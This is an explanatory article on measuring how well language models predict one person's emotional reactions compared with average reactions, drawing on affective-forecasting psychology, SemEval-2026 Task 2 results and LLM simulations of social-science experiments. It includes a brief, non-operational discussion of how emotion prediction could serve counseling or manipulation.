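# Measuring how well language models predict an individual person's emotional reactions

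## What it means to predict one person's feelings about a message

Computer scientists have worked for decades on detecting emotion in text. Most of their systems label the text itself, for example by marking a review as positive or a post as angry. Predicting an individual's reaction instead means saying what one particular person will feel on reading a message, given some information about that person. Researchers usually check the prediction against the person's own report. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this task easy to attempt, since anyone can describe a person in ordinary words and ask the model how that person would react.

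Buechel and Hahn (2022) use the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" as an example in *EmoBank*, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with emotion ratings. The journalist who wrote it probably expressed no emotion. An Italian supporter reads it with joy and a French supporter with dismay. If most readers follow neither team, the most common reaction may well be indifference. The writer's emotion, the emotion most readers report and the emotion a particular reader reports are therefore separate quantities, and a model can predict any one of them correctly but get the others wrong.

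In *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguished the emotion in a text from the general reader's emotion and each individual reader's emotion. They asked 36 people how they themselves would feel on reading each of 3,111 short texts, took the majority answer as the general reader's emotion, and compared the individual and majority answers with the emotion in the text. Among the social media posts with neutral wording, 81.6% drew a negative majority reaction. Some of that gap may be error, because an automatic classifier, not the writers, labelled the emotion in the texts.

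Researchers can ask writers directly what they felt, and the answers often differ from what readers guess. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 posts from people who also stated what they had felt and what they had expressed. Three readers then tried to guess the author's answers for each of 1,440 posts. On F1, a measure of correct labeling that runs from 0 to 1, individual readers scored 0.47 against the author and 0.57 against one another, so the impression they shared was partly wrong. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports that labels from both human and model annotators also differ from the writers' own.

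Those readers were guessing at someone else's feelings, so their guesses don't measure reader emotion either. The "reader" ratings in EmoBank don't measure it, despite their name, because Buechel and Hahn asked raters what an average reader would feel and told them to leave out their own feelings.

### Why two people feel differently

Appraisal theory, a leading psychological account of these differences, holds that a person's emotion follows from how they judge an event. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) describes appraisal as assessing what an event means for a person's concerns, including their needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs. This includes judging whether the event matters to their goals, whether it helps or obstructs them, who caused it, how certain it is, and whether they can do anything about it. On one version of the theory,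 an event that matters, obstructs a goal and looks hard to cope with produces fear. People can react differently to the same event because they appraise it differently, but the same appraisals should produce the same emotion from person to person. The most useful facts about a reader are therefore what they want and believe about the matter at hand. Nationality helps with the football headline only as a clue to which team someone wanted to win, and it is misleading for the Italian who hates football. Even with good information, the theory has limits as a forecasting tool. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, writes that her field can get us "to the neighborhood, but not to the street address", and notes that similar events can provoke different emotions in the same person at different times.

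### How researchers measure a feeling

Only the reader has direct access to what they feel, so most studies rely on self-report, often using numerical scales. Valence scales run from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal scales run from calm to activated. Some studies add dominance, the sense of being in control. In *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), 291 people in the United Kingdom rated their own reactions to Facebook news posts on scales from 1 to 7, with rows of cartoon figures illustrating the numbers.

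Rating scales lose a good deal of information about a feeling. Fear and anger can get the same two ratings, unpleasant and activated, although they call for different responses. Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, note that a single rating given afterwards can be the same whether the feeling grew or faded. They accept such ratings for brief material with a steady emotional tone, a description that fits many of the short messages used to test language models. People may also shade their answers toward what seems respectable, or may be poor observers of themselves. *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence* lists both problems among the reasons self-reports and bodily measures disagree.

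Emotion labels distinguish fear from anger by having people choose from a list, often joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, plus "neutral". But Ellsworth observes that someone whose experience matches none of the labels will pick an approximation. In iNews, "happy" was the third most frequent choice even though the news skewed negative, and Hu and Collier suspect the reason is that the list had only one positive category. A label without an intensity rating also doesn't show the difference between mild annoyance and fury.

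Researchers can collect likes and other clicks on social media in large numbers without a questionnaire. But likes are public, and people also like a friend's post out of loyalty or a sad announcement to show support. A missing like may mean that the person disliked the post, was indifferent to it or never saw it. Likes are worth predicting as behavior that feelings influence, but this is a different task from predicting the feelings themselves.

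Bodily signals can also be measured without a questionnaire. Skin conductance rises with small changes in sweating and tracks arousal, including reactions that the person cannot control or does not notice, but it does not show which emotion is present. Winkler and Appel add that deep breathing and novelty affect it, and that about a tenth of people show no variation. Software that reads facial movements does best with happiness and worse with negative emotions, and it may mistake concentration for anger. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, pupil size and skin conductance predicted how aroused people said they felt, but only to a limited degree and differently for pleasant and unpleasant states. Facial expressions are much better for predicting average feelings than one person's. Using reactions to 2,185 videos, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in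 multiple cultures* reports that facial expressions predicted the average experience of each video very accurately, while individuals varied widely in what they showed.

### The parts of a reaction

The gap between predicting averages and predicting individuals has a simple mathematical form. Let y be the rating that one person gives one message:

y = overall mean + message + person + person-by-message + noise

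The overall mean is the average rating across all people and messages. The message effect is how far this message moves people from that mean on average. The person effect is how far this person's ratings are above or below everyone else's, on average across messages. The person-by-message effect is how far this person's reaction to this message differs from the sum of those three terms, apart from noise. Noise is the part of the rating that would change if the same person answered again.

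Suppose the overall mean for valence is 4 on a 7-point scale, and the football headline has a message effect of zero because joy and dismay cancel out. Giulia, an Italian supporter, tends to rate everything half a point high. The mean, message effect and person effect add up to a predicted rating of 4 + 0 + 0.5 = 4.5, but she answers 7. Marc, a French supporter who tends to rate everything half a point low, has a predicted rating of 3.5 but answers 1. The remaining 2.5 points, upward for Giulia and downward for Marc, are the person-by-message effect plus noise.

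Separating the person-by-message effect from noise requires asking the same person about the same message more than once. This is awkward with emotions, because a result no longer surprises someone who already knows it. In iNews, differences between posts accounted for 13.1% of the variance in arousal ratings, and adding differences between people raised the figure to 31.7%. The other 68.3% combines the person-by-message effect and noise, in proportions that Hu and Collier's model does not estimate.

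The person-by-message effect also determines whether tailoring messages to individuals is useful. If the effect were zero for everybody, people would still differ in their general level of response, but the same message would work best for all of them.

### Scores for a prediction

Studies in this area often use the same few scores. In the first four examples below, one person rates four posts 2, 4, 5 and 7, and a model predicts 2, 5, 5 and 4.

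| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | Share of predictions equal to the person's answer | Two of four match: 50% |
| Accuracy within one point | Share of predictions no more than one scale point away | Three of four: 75% |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between prediction and answer, ignoring direction | Misses of 0, 1, 0 and 3 average 1.0 |
| Within-person correlation | For one person, how well predictions rank different messages | The four pairs correlate at 0.57 |
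| Across-person correlation | For one message, how well predictions rank different people | Three people answer 2, 4 and 6; predictions of 3, 4 and 5 correlate at 1.0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible | 80% agreement where chance gives 68%: 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no answers | 10 of 20 likes found, with 10 false alarms in 80 other posts: 0.375 |

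Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Within one person, the person effect is constant and drops out of the correlation, which leaves the message effect and the person-by-message effect. Across people reading one message, the message effect drops out instead. A model can therefore get a high within-person correlation by predicting which posts people generally enjoy, without using any information about the person.

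For numerical ratings, Buechel and Hahn recommend correlation or mean absolute error. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient are for labels and yes-or-no answers, where they correct a weakness of plain accuracy. In the table's last row, the person liked 20 of 100 posts and the model's predictions were right for 80, but a program that always predicted "no like" would also be right for 80. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from two independent sets of answers with the same totals, here 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and divides the result by the largest value it could have: (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The program that always predicts "no like" gets a kappa of 0. The Matthews coefficient multiplies the correct likes by the correct non-likes, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals (predicted likes, actual likes,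 predicted non-likes, actual non-likes): (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 0.375. The two scores are equal here because the model predicts exactly as many likes as the person gave.

### What the model learns about the person

A model with no information about the reader can only predict a typical reaction. The usual remedy is a persona prompt, which describes the person and tells the model to answer as that person would. For example, a prompt might describe a 54-year-old woman in Leeds who votes Labour, distrusts tabloids and worries easily, then request her arousal rating of a news post. Hu and Collier based their prompts on a survey of demographics, politics, news habits and personality. Yang and colleagues used scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. They warn that models tend to imitate the stereotype of a trait instead of judging events as people with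 that trait do.

Alternatively, the researcher can show the model the person's past responses. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and a prompt with several few-shot. Hu and Collier supplied 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a person's earlier ratings and asked for the next one. Past ratings carry information that a description may lack, such as how the person uses the scale. An improvement from examples may therefore come entirely from the person effect, and researchers need a separate check to find out whether the model has also learned what moves this particular reader.

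### One prediction, several uses

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a letter about an overdue bill will make a certain man so ashamed that he leaves it unopened. A debt counselor can use the prediction to write a gentler letter. An advertiser can use it to sell him a loan by promising relief from the shame, and a fraudster can use it to word a fake demand that makes the shame worse. The capability is dual-use because the same prediction, with the same score on any accuracy test, serves all three purposes. Yang and colleagues list mental health support as an application of their dataset and targeted manipulation as a risk.

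The counselor, the advertiser and the fraudster all want to influence him, which is not wrong in itself. Persuasion tries to change what someone believes or does through communication, and in its unobjectionable form it offers reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgment or exploits a weakness in it, for example with a false deadline or pressure on a known insecurity. Philosophers disagree about the exact boundary, and European Union law now prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. Both unobjectionable persuasion and manipulation can arouse emotion. A warning that frightens a smoker with accurate facts about lung cancer produces a fear that fits the danger, whereas the fake demand produces fear of a debt that does not exist. One practical test is whether the message would still work if the recipient knew how and why the sender had chosen it. The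 counselor's message would still work if she explained her choice of words to the man, but the fraudster's would not. A tailored message may or may not be manipulative, and a measured change in someone's opinion shows that the message had influence but not whether it manipulated them.

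## Forecasts of later feelings by people and by models

Predicting how a reader will feel about a message is an example of what psychologists call affective forecasting, the prediction of future feelings. Since the 1990s, they have studied how well people do this, mostly for their own feelings. Their results suggest how accurate a language model must be to match people. The results also bear on whether a forecaster should imagine the person's situation or look up how that person, or other people, have felt before. In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems, ran a contest that allows a similar comparison for computers.

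### Predicting one's own feelings

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert did much of the early work on how people predict their own feelings. For *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after the decision on whether to grant them tenure, a permanent post. On a 7-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got tenure and 3.4 if they did not. Others who had gone through the decision in the previous five years rated their actual happiness at about 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they had not. The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points, but the actual difference was about half a point.

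Wilson and Gilbert later named this pattern the impact bias, meaning that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them, how long the effect will last, or both. The tenure study compared two different groups of people, so it doesn't measure any one person's forecasting error. But *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) lists many settings where the bias appears, such as football results, election defeats and failed driving tests. One explanation is that people think only about the event and forget everything else that will fill their days. Another is that they picture their first reaction and don't foresee getting used to the event. In 2005, Ubel and colleagues tested exercises meant to correct both errors, and according to Walsh and Ayton, only the exercises about getting used to things clearly reduced the bias.

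Part of the bias may come from how the questions are worded. A typical study asks people who are thinking about an exam how happy they will be afterwards, then later asks how happy they are without mentioning the exam. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that forecasters take the first question to mean "how will you feel about the exam?" They had people predict, and later report, both their feelings about an event and their feelings in general, for an election result and for an exam grade. People predicted the strength of their feelings about the event accurately and overestimated only their feelings in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that the critics had overlooked much contrary evidence and left relevant studies out of their meta-analysis. The two sides disagree mainly about how strong feelings are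 at first, and less about how long they last. Either way, researchers testing reactions to messages have to choose between asking "how does this post make you feel?" and "how do you feel?", since the answers can differ.

Biased forecasts can still rank people correctly. If everybody expected reactions exactly twice as strong as the real ones, the mean absolute error would be large but the correlation would be perfect. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) pooled studies that measured how the same people expected to feel and how they later felt, and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between the two. This correlation is modest, given that people know their own tastes and history better than any model does.

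### Asking someone who has been there

Gilbert proposed a remedy that psychologists call surrogation, which is to ignore the description of an event and rely on the report of someone who has already experienced it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested this on women about to go on a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some of the women saw a photograph of the man and a profile with details such as his height, hometown and favorite movie. Others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw only the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, on reactions to an evaluation by a peer, gave the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the gain in accuracy across this research at 30 to 60 percent. The samples were small (25 for the dates,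 88 for the evaluation). Three quarters of the participants in the dating experiment expected the profile to be more useful than the rating.

A person's report of how an experience felt can reflect things that a description of the experience leaves out. In an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson that Walsh and Ayton summarize, participants received a prize and then did a tedious task. People who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted their own feelings well, while people who knew what the prize was and that a task would follow predicted theirs badly, apparently because they pictured the prize and forgot the tedium.

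In the equation for a rating, another woman's rating of the same man combines the effect of the event, which she shares with the forecaster, with her own person effect, her particular reaction to him, and noise. If a share s of the variance in ratings comes from differences between events, copying one other person's rating gives an average squared error of 2(1 − s) times the variance. Always guessing the overall average gives an error equal to the variance, so copying is more accurate only if s is more than one half.

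Another possible explanation for the speed-date result is that a stranger's rating helped simply by indicating how enjoyable such dates usually are, whatever the man was like. Giving a third group the average rating for all the dates would separate the two explanations. The students also got their reports from fellow students, and a report may help less when it comes from someone less similar. For example, someone who supports Italy would learn little from a stranger's reaction to the World Cup headline if the stranger might be French.

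Outside a laboratory, people who hear how someone felt about an event usually learn about the event too. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine having kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. A sample of ten patients had averaged 6.5, just below the respondents' average of 6.8 for their own current happiness. Respondents who knew only the patients' average made predictions closest to it, those who read only about dialysis made predictions furthest from it, and those who had both were in between.

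In later experiments with an invented illness, people given no description still predicted more happiness than the patients reported when the patients' average was low, and less when it was high, whether the average came from 10 patients or 1,000. Walsh and Ayton consider this discounting a mistake, and for an average of 1,000 patients they are probably right. With a single stranger's report, though, moving the prediction toward the middle is sensible, for the reason in the equation above. Nobody in these experiments developed the illness, so predictions could only be judged by how close they were to the patients' average. The experiments show how people use other people's reports, but they are weak evidence about how much the reports help.

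### Predicting someone else's feelings

William Ickes developed the best-known measure of how accurately one person infers another's thoughts and feelings. In the version that Ickes, Stinson and colleagues introduced in *Naturalistic Social Cognition* (1990), two strangers wait together in a room while a hidden camera films them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, each watches it again, with the tape stopped where the other person stopped it, and guesses what the other wrote. Judges give each guess 0 points if it is essentially different from what the person wrote, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. Empathic accuracy is the total as a percentage of the maximum. In later summaries, Ickes reported scores of around 20% for strangers and up to about 35% for close friends or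 spouses.

People usually try to predict someone's feelings more accurately by imagining themselves in that person's place. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested whether this works. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, spotted lies, and predicted their spouses' preferences and opinions. Some were told to take the other person's perspective, which most people asked beforehand expected to help. It did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, lowered it slightly overall. Participants given this instruction relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the last experiment, participants who could first talk with the other person predicted more accurately, which is less surprising because a conversation can reveal the answer.

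The human results in these studies cannot be averaged into a single score because they come from different tasks. They are a correlation of 0.28 for predicting one's own future feelings, 20% on Ickes's scale, and an F1 of 0.47, which Bagdon and colleagues measured for readers guessing a writer's emotion. None of the studies had people predict how a particular stranger would rate a particular message. But they all show that someone with only a description and their imagination does poorly, so matching such a person is not much of an achievement for a model. A forecaster who can talk to the person first or see how similar people reacted would be a more demanding human comparison.

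### Reading feelings from diary entries

Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 2*, based the computer contest on entries that US service-industry workers wrote during seven two-week periods between 2021 and 2024. The workers described how they were feeling, either in a short essay or in a list of feeling words, and rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2. The ratings are self-reports, as in the studies of readers, but they describe the writer's mood at the time of writing rather than a reaction to a message.

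Thirty-one teams submitted predictions to the contest, which had three subtasks. In Subtask 1, teams predicted the valence and arousal that went with each text. In Subtask 2A, they predicted how far each person's next rating would be from the latest one, and in Subtask 2B, they predicted longer-term change in the person's general disposition. The training data contained 2,764 entries by 137 people, typically about six and a half hours apart.

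Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, came first in Subtasks 1 and 2A. They tried three methods:

- They gave a language model example texts with the ratings that went with them, and asked it to rate new ones. They experimented with GPT-OSS 120B and used the stronger GPT-5 for the final entry.
- They built a statistical model that assigns a probability to every combination of valence, arousal and a few features of the text. Each element has its own weight, and each pair of elements has another, which lets the model learn, for instance, that a certain kind of wording tends to go with low valence. For forecasts, the change in each rating was a further element.
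- For Subtask 2A they also trained a small neural network on a person's latest ratings, the previous change and a short list of numbers that the network learned for each person. They ran it with and without the texts.

The language model, GPT-5, did best on Subtask 1, where scores combine the within-person correlation with a correlation for how well the predictions rank people by their average level. It scored 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. The organizers' baseline, a simple regression on a numerical summary of the text from the 2018 language model BERT, scored 0.557 and 0.299. In *AI4PC-Howard University at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Shah, Shah and Aryal (2026) nearly matched GPT-5 for valence with a much smaller model, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT). They scored 0.665 for valence but only 0.468 for arousal.

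Examples from the same person gave little overall advantage over examples from other people. With 15 examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS scored 0.647 for valence using the same person's examples and 0.629 using other people's, and a variant of the second prompt reached 0.657. For some people, however, their own examples made a large difference. One worker wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and chose a valence of 2, the middle of the scale. The model predicted 4 without that worker's earlier entries and 2 with them. The model also tended to choose ratings that were too strong, so the team told it to pick the weakest one that the text supported. This error is in the same direction as the impact bias, but the model was judging present feelings from a text, so the cause is probably different.

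### Forecasting the next change

In Subtask 2A, the best predictor was a rating the person had already given. The organizers' strongest baseline used only the latest rating and none of the text. *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* (Noor, Latif and colleagues, 2026) reports further comparisons on the same 46 test cases, one per person. The table gives correlations and mean absolute errors for the predicted change.

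| Forecast | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation | Valence error | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change for anyone | none | none | 1.261 | 0.696 |
| Text alone | 0.290 | 0.199 | 1.294 | 0.744 |
| Text and latest rating | 0.430 | 0.405 | 1.251 | 0.708 |
| Latest rating alone | 0.615 | 0.670 | 1.168 | 0.638 |
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues' network | 0.675 | 0.683 | 1.118 | 0.689 |
| Noor and colleagues' numerical model | 0.659 | 0.658 | 1.051 | 0.645 |

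Correlations above 0.6 look impressive next to the 0.28 for people's forecasts of their own feelings. Most of that height is arithmetic. A person who has just chosen the top of the scale can only stay there or go down, and extreme ratings in general tend to precede more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Let ρ be the correlation between consecutive ratings, and suppose that ratings have the same variance σ² at both times. The change then has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ², and its covariance with the starting rating is −(1 − ρ)σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

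correlation of starting rating and change = −√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

Noor and colleagues report ρ values of 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal. The formula turns these into −0.58 and −0.62, so a program that always predicts a move back toward the average should score about 0.58 and 0.62. The baseline actually scored 0.615 and 0.670. If a person's next rating were unrelated to the latest one, the expected score would be about 0.71, so a forecaster can score higher on this measure when feelings are harder to predict. Scoring the next rating instead of the change would avoid this problem, and the same valence forecast would then have a correlation of about 0.34.

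The winning network looks less impressive by average error than by correlation. Its valence predictions are off by 1.12 points on average, compared with 1.26 for predicting no change for anyone. For arousal, its error is almost the same as that of predicting no change, and larger than the baseline's. With only 46 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.615 runs from about 0.40 to 0.77, which includes the winner's 0.675. Hryhoryeva and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences on the leaderboard. Their statistical model is far more elaborate than the baseline, but its correlations on the test cases matched the baseline's to three decimal places.

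Both teams concluded that recent ratings forecast short-term change better than text does, and the comparison of text alone with the latest rating alone supports this. Noor and colleagues add that text acts as noise and makes forecasts worse, but the evidence for this is less convincing, because a well-fitted model can ignore a useless input. The drop in the valence score from 0.615 to 0.430 when text was added is more likely to have happened because the model had too few examples to learn which of the hundreds of numbers describing each text to ignore. Adding text lowered the scores of Hryhoryeva and colleagues' smaller network only slightly. Across the seven settings that they ran with and without text while predicting valence and arousal together, the average correlation on their development data was 0.596 without text and 0.586 with it for valence, and 0.594 and 0.587 for arousal.

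Newer language models also did poorly without training on the task. Dinh (2026), in *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, all of which have since been replaced by stronger models. To forecast the next change in a person's feelings, Dinh started from a formula for regression to the mean and let a model adjust the result. The adjustments made the forecasts worse, and the forecasts varied far too little, with a standard deviation of 0.41 compared with 1.73 for the real changes. Jumakhan, Assad and colleagues (2026), in *Ajman University at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, had to design their system around the same tendency. Forecasts should vary somewhat less than the real changes when the forecaster is uncertain, but forecasts that hardly vary cannot identify the people whose feelings are about to change sharply.

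Language models were more useful for predicting longer-term change, at least relative to a weak starting point. When Dinh had a model reason step by step before giving a number, the valence correlation rose from −0.185 to 0.129 and the average error fell from 0.899 to 0.422, but the entry still did worse than systems trained on the data. *UAlberta at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Ho, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won this part, which read each person's texts in order. The same team used time-series forecasting to predict the next change. The task was also hard for Shah and colleagues, who reached a correlation of 0.348 for arousal but only 0.046 for valence.

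### Whether evidence about feelings beats imagination

In the human studies, evidence about feelings helped more than imagination. Gilbert's students did better with another student's report than with a profile, and Eyal's participants gained from talking but not from imagining. The contest results appear consistent with this, since the latest rating was a better predictor than the text. However, the contest is a poor test of imagination because the texts describe the present and the forecasts concern a moment several hours later. A few entries mention what is coming, such as a shift about to start or a Halloween party that evening, but no system received a description of the next event the way Gilbert's students received a profile of their date.

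Subtask 1 allows a fairer comparison because its texts describe the moment being predicted. Noor and colleagues found that the average of a person's last three valence ratings ranked people by their average valence with a correlation of 0.835, partly because the two averages share many of the same ratings. But it failed to rank one person's entries, with a correlation of −0.088. A small model that read only the text scored 0.728 between people and 0.576 within a person's entries. Past ratings indicate a person's usual level, but detecting departures from it requires information about the present. The correlation between consecutive valence ratings is consistent with this. It was 0.337 across the whole dataset but close to zero within individuals, so it mostly reflected stable differences between people.

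Unlike a diary entry, a message can draw reactions from many people. In Hu and Collier's data on arousal after news posts, the posts explained 13.1% of the variance and differences between people explained a further 18.6%. These shares allow a rough estimate of how well each kind of evidence predicts one person's rating of a post. If the two effects are independent, a random reader's rating should correlate with that person's at only 0.13. The average rating from a very large number of readers should reach √0.131, or 0.36. The average of many of the person's own ratings of other posts should reach √0.186, or 0.43, and the two averages together should reach √0.317, or 0.56. For this kind of material, then, a single stranger's rating predicts little, and a person's own ratings of other posts predict slightly better than a large crowd's ratings of the same post. A sound benchmark has to include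 both the person's own ratings and the crowd's.

A persona prompt is close to the instruction that failed to help Eyal's participants. Adding the person's earlier ratings to the prompt makes it more like asking that person directly. The analogy is loose, because a model may draw on what it has learned about thousands of similar people. But even perfectly accurate averages for those people leave out the person-by-message effect, such as Giulia's joy at the football headline. To predict her joy, a forecaster has to know which team she supports and work out what the result means to her.

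## Predicting how the average person feels

Language models predict average emotional reactions well, and most of the striking results about models and human feelings concern averages. A health agency choosing one poster for a whole city needs only the average. A prediction of the average reaction to the headline would be of little use to Giulia and Marc, the two football supporters.

### Ratings of film clips and photographs

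*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 519 people who watched short clips, mainly from Hollywood movies. The 354 clips came in two sets. People rated from 1 to 9 how strongly each clip made them feel emotions such as disgust. There were 34 emotions and 14 broader dimensions to rate. Each participant rated only nine or ten of these 48 items, for 30 to 39 clips, and Suominen averaged ten people's ratings for every combination of clip and item.

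GPT-4.1 could not process video, so it received eight still frames from each clip, a transcript of any speech, and the question that people had answered. Its answers varied from run to run, so Suominen collected ten and averaged them. The model's averages correlated with the human averages at 0.71 for the first set of clips and 0.77 for the second. The correlation was 0.80 for 300 photographs that 124 volunteers had rated for valence, arousal and six basic emotions in an earlier study. The model cannot have memorized the ratings of the clips, because Suominen's group ran it in May 2025, before publishing them. A newer model, Grok 4.1, did no better in January 2026, with correlations of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.80.

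Accuracy varied by emotion. In the second set of clips, the correlation was 0.95 for disgust but 0.25 for feeling focused. GPT-4.1 also tended to predict no feeling when people reported a mild one, possibly because it had no access to music or tone of voice.

The table compares the model with people, using the median across the 48 items. The third row is an estimate, explained below.

| Correlation between | First set | Second set |
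|---|---|---|
| One person and the average of the others | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Five people and five others | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Five people and ten others (estimate) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 and the average of ten people | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Suominen concludes that GPT-4.1 predicts the average better than a single person does, and that it agrees with people at least as well as two groups of five agree with each other. The comparison with groups favors the model, because it was scored against the average of ten people, which is less noisy than an average of five. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). The correlations between the groups of five imply that r is about 0.25 for the first set and 0.43 for the second. These values also reproduce the table's first row, which suggests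 that the formula fits the data. They imply that five people would predict the average of ten others slightly better than GPT-4.1 did. The model was about as accurate as the average of three or four people, and it cost roughly 3% as much as the human ratings.

### What averaging removes

Suppose four people rate three charity appeals for valence, from 1 to 7, and a model makes the same predictions for all of them.

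| | Appeal A | Appeal B | Appeal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model's prediction | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The model predicts the average ratings exactly, with a correlation of 1.0 and no error, but it misses individual ratings by 1.17 points on average. Its within-person correlation is 1.0 for Ana and −1.0 for Ben, who likes the appeals in the opposite order. It predicts the same rating for all four people on any single appeal, so it can't help identify who will like that appeal. Swapping Ana's ratings with Ben's would not change the bottom two rows. A charity that relied on the model would send everyone appeal C, which Ben likes least.

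Larger groups make the effect stronger. If differences between messages account for a share m of the variance in single ratings, and different readers rate each message, their share of the variance in averages of n readers is:

share = m ÷ (m + (1 − m) ÷ n)

For arousal after the news posts in Hu and Collier's data, differences between messages accounted for 13.1% of the variance in single readers' ratings (m = 0.131). That share rises to 60% for averages of ten readers and 94% for averages of a hundred. A model that predicted every message effect perfectly, and nothing else, would therefore correlate at 0.36 with single readers' ratings, 0.78 with averages of ten and 0.97 with averages of a hundred, even though its predictions would be the same in all three cases.

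By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1's predictions would have correlated with one viewer's reactions to the film clips at roughly 0.37 for the first set and 0.55 for the second. Even a perfect prediction of the average would reach only 0.50 and 0.66, and doing better would require information about the viewer. To test whether a model does better, researchers need datasets that keep each person's own ratings.

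### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments on messages usually assign people at random to read different messages or none, then compare the groups' average answers. The difference is the treatment effect. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could forecast the effects in one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

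*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) extended this approach to 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, the experimental material and the survey question, and asked how such people would answer. They then calculated effects from the simulated answers as they would from real ones. If the simulated people's average support for a policy was 4.6 after reading a message and 4.0 without it, the predicted effect was 0.6.

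*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of the work that covered slightly more effects and fewer participants. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and pooled human forecasts were about as accurate. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results are unlikely to explain it. It was lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

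GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Like people's exaggerated forecasts of their own feelings, this error does not lower the correlation. The exaggeration doesn't matter when choosing the better of two messages, but it does when deciding whether either is worth sending.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) also notes that correlations in the earlier version were low for demographic interaction effects, such as how much more a message moves women than men. This weakness matters more for predicting individuals, because predicting such effects is the first step from the average toward the individual. The low correlations may come partly from the human data, since differences between groups are often small and experiments measure them imprecisely. Cui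 and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, recovering 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions (summarized in *The AI interviewer*). This evidence is less direct, because an interaction in these experiments may involve two features of the situation instead of a trait of the person.

Training on individual answers can improve these simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants, and their best model came closer to the distribution of answers in studies left out of its training. Matching a distribution is harder than matching an average because the model must predict how many people give each answer, but it doesn't have to predict which people give it. In the charity example, a model could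 correctly predict that the ratings of appeal C would be 2, 5, 6 and 7 and still wrongly assign the 2 to Ana.

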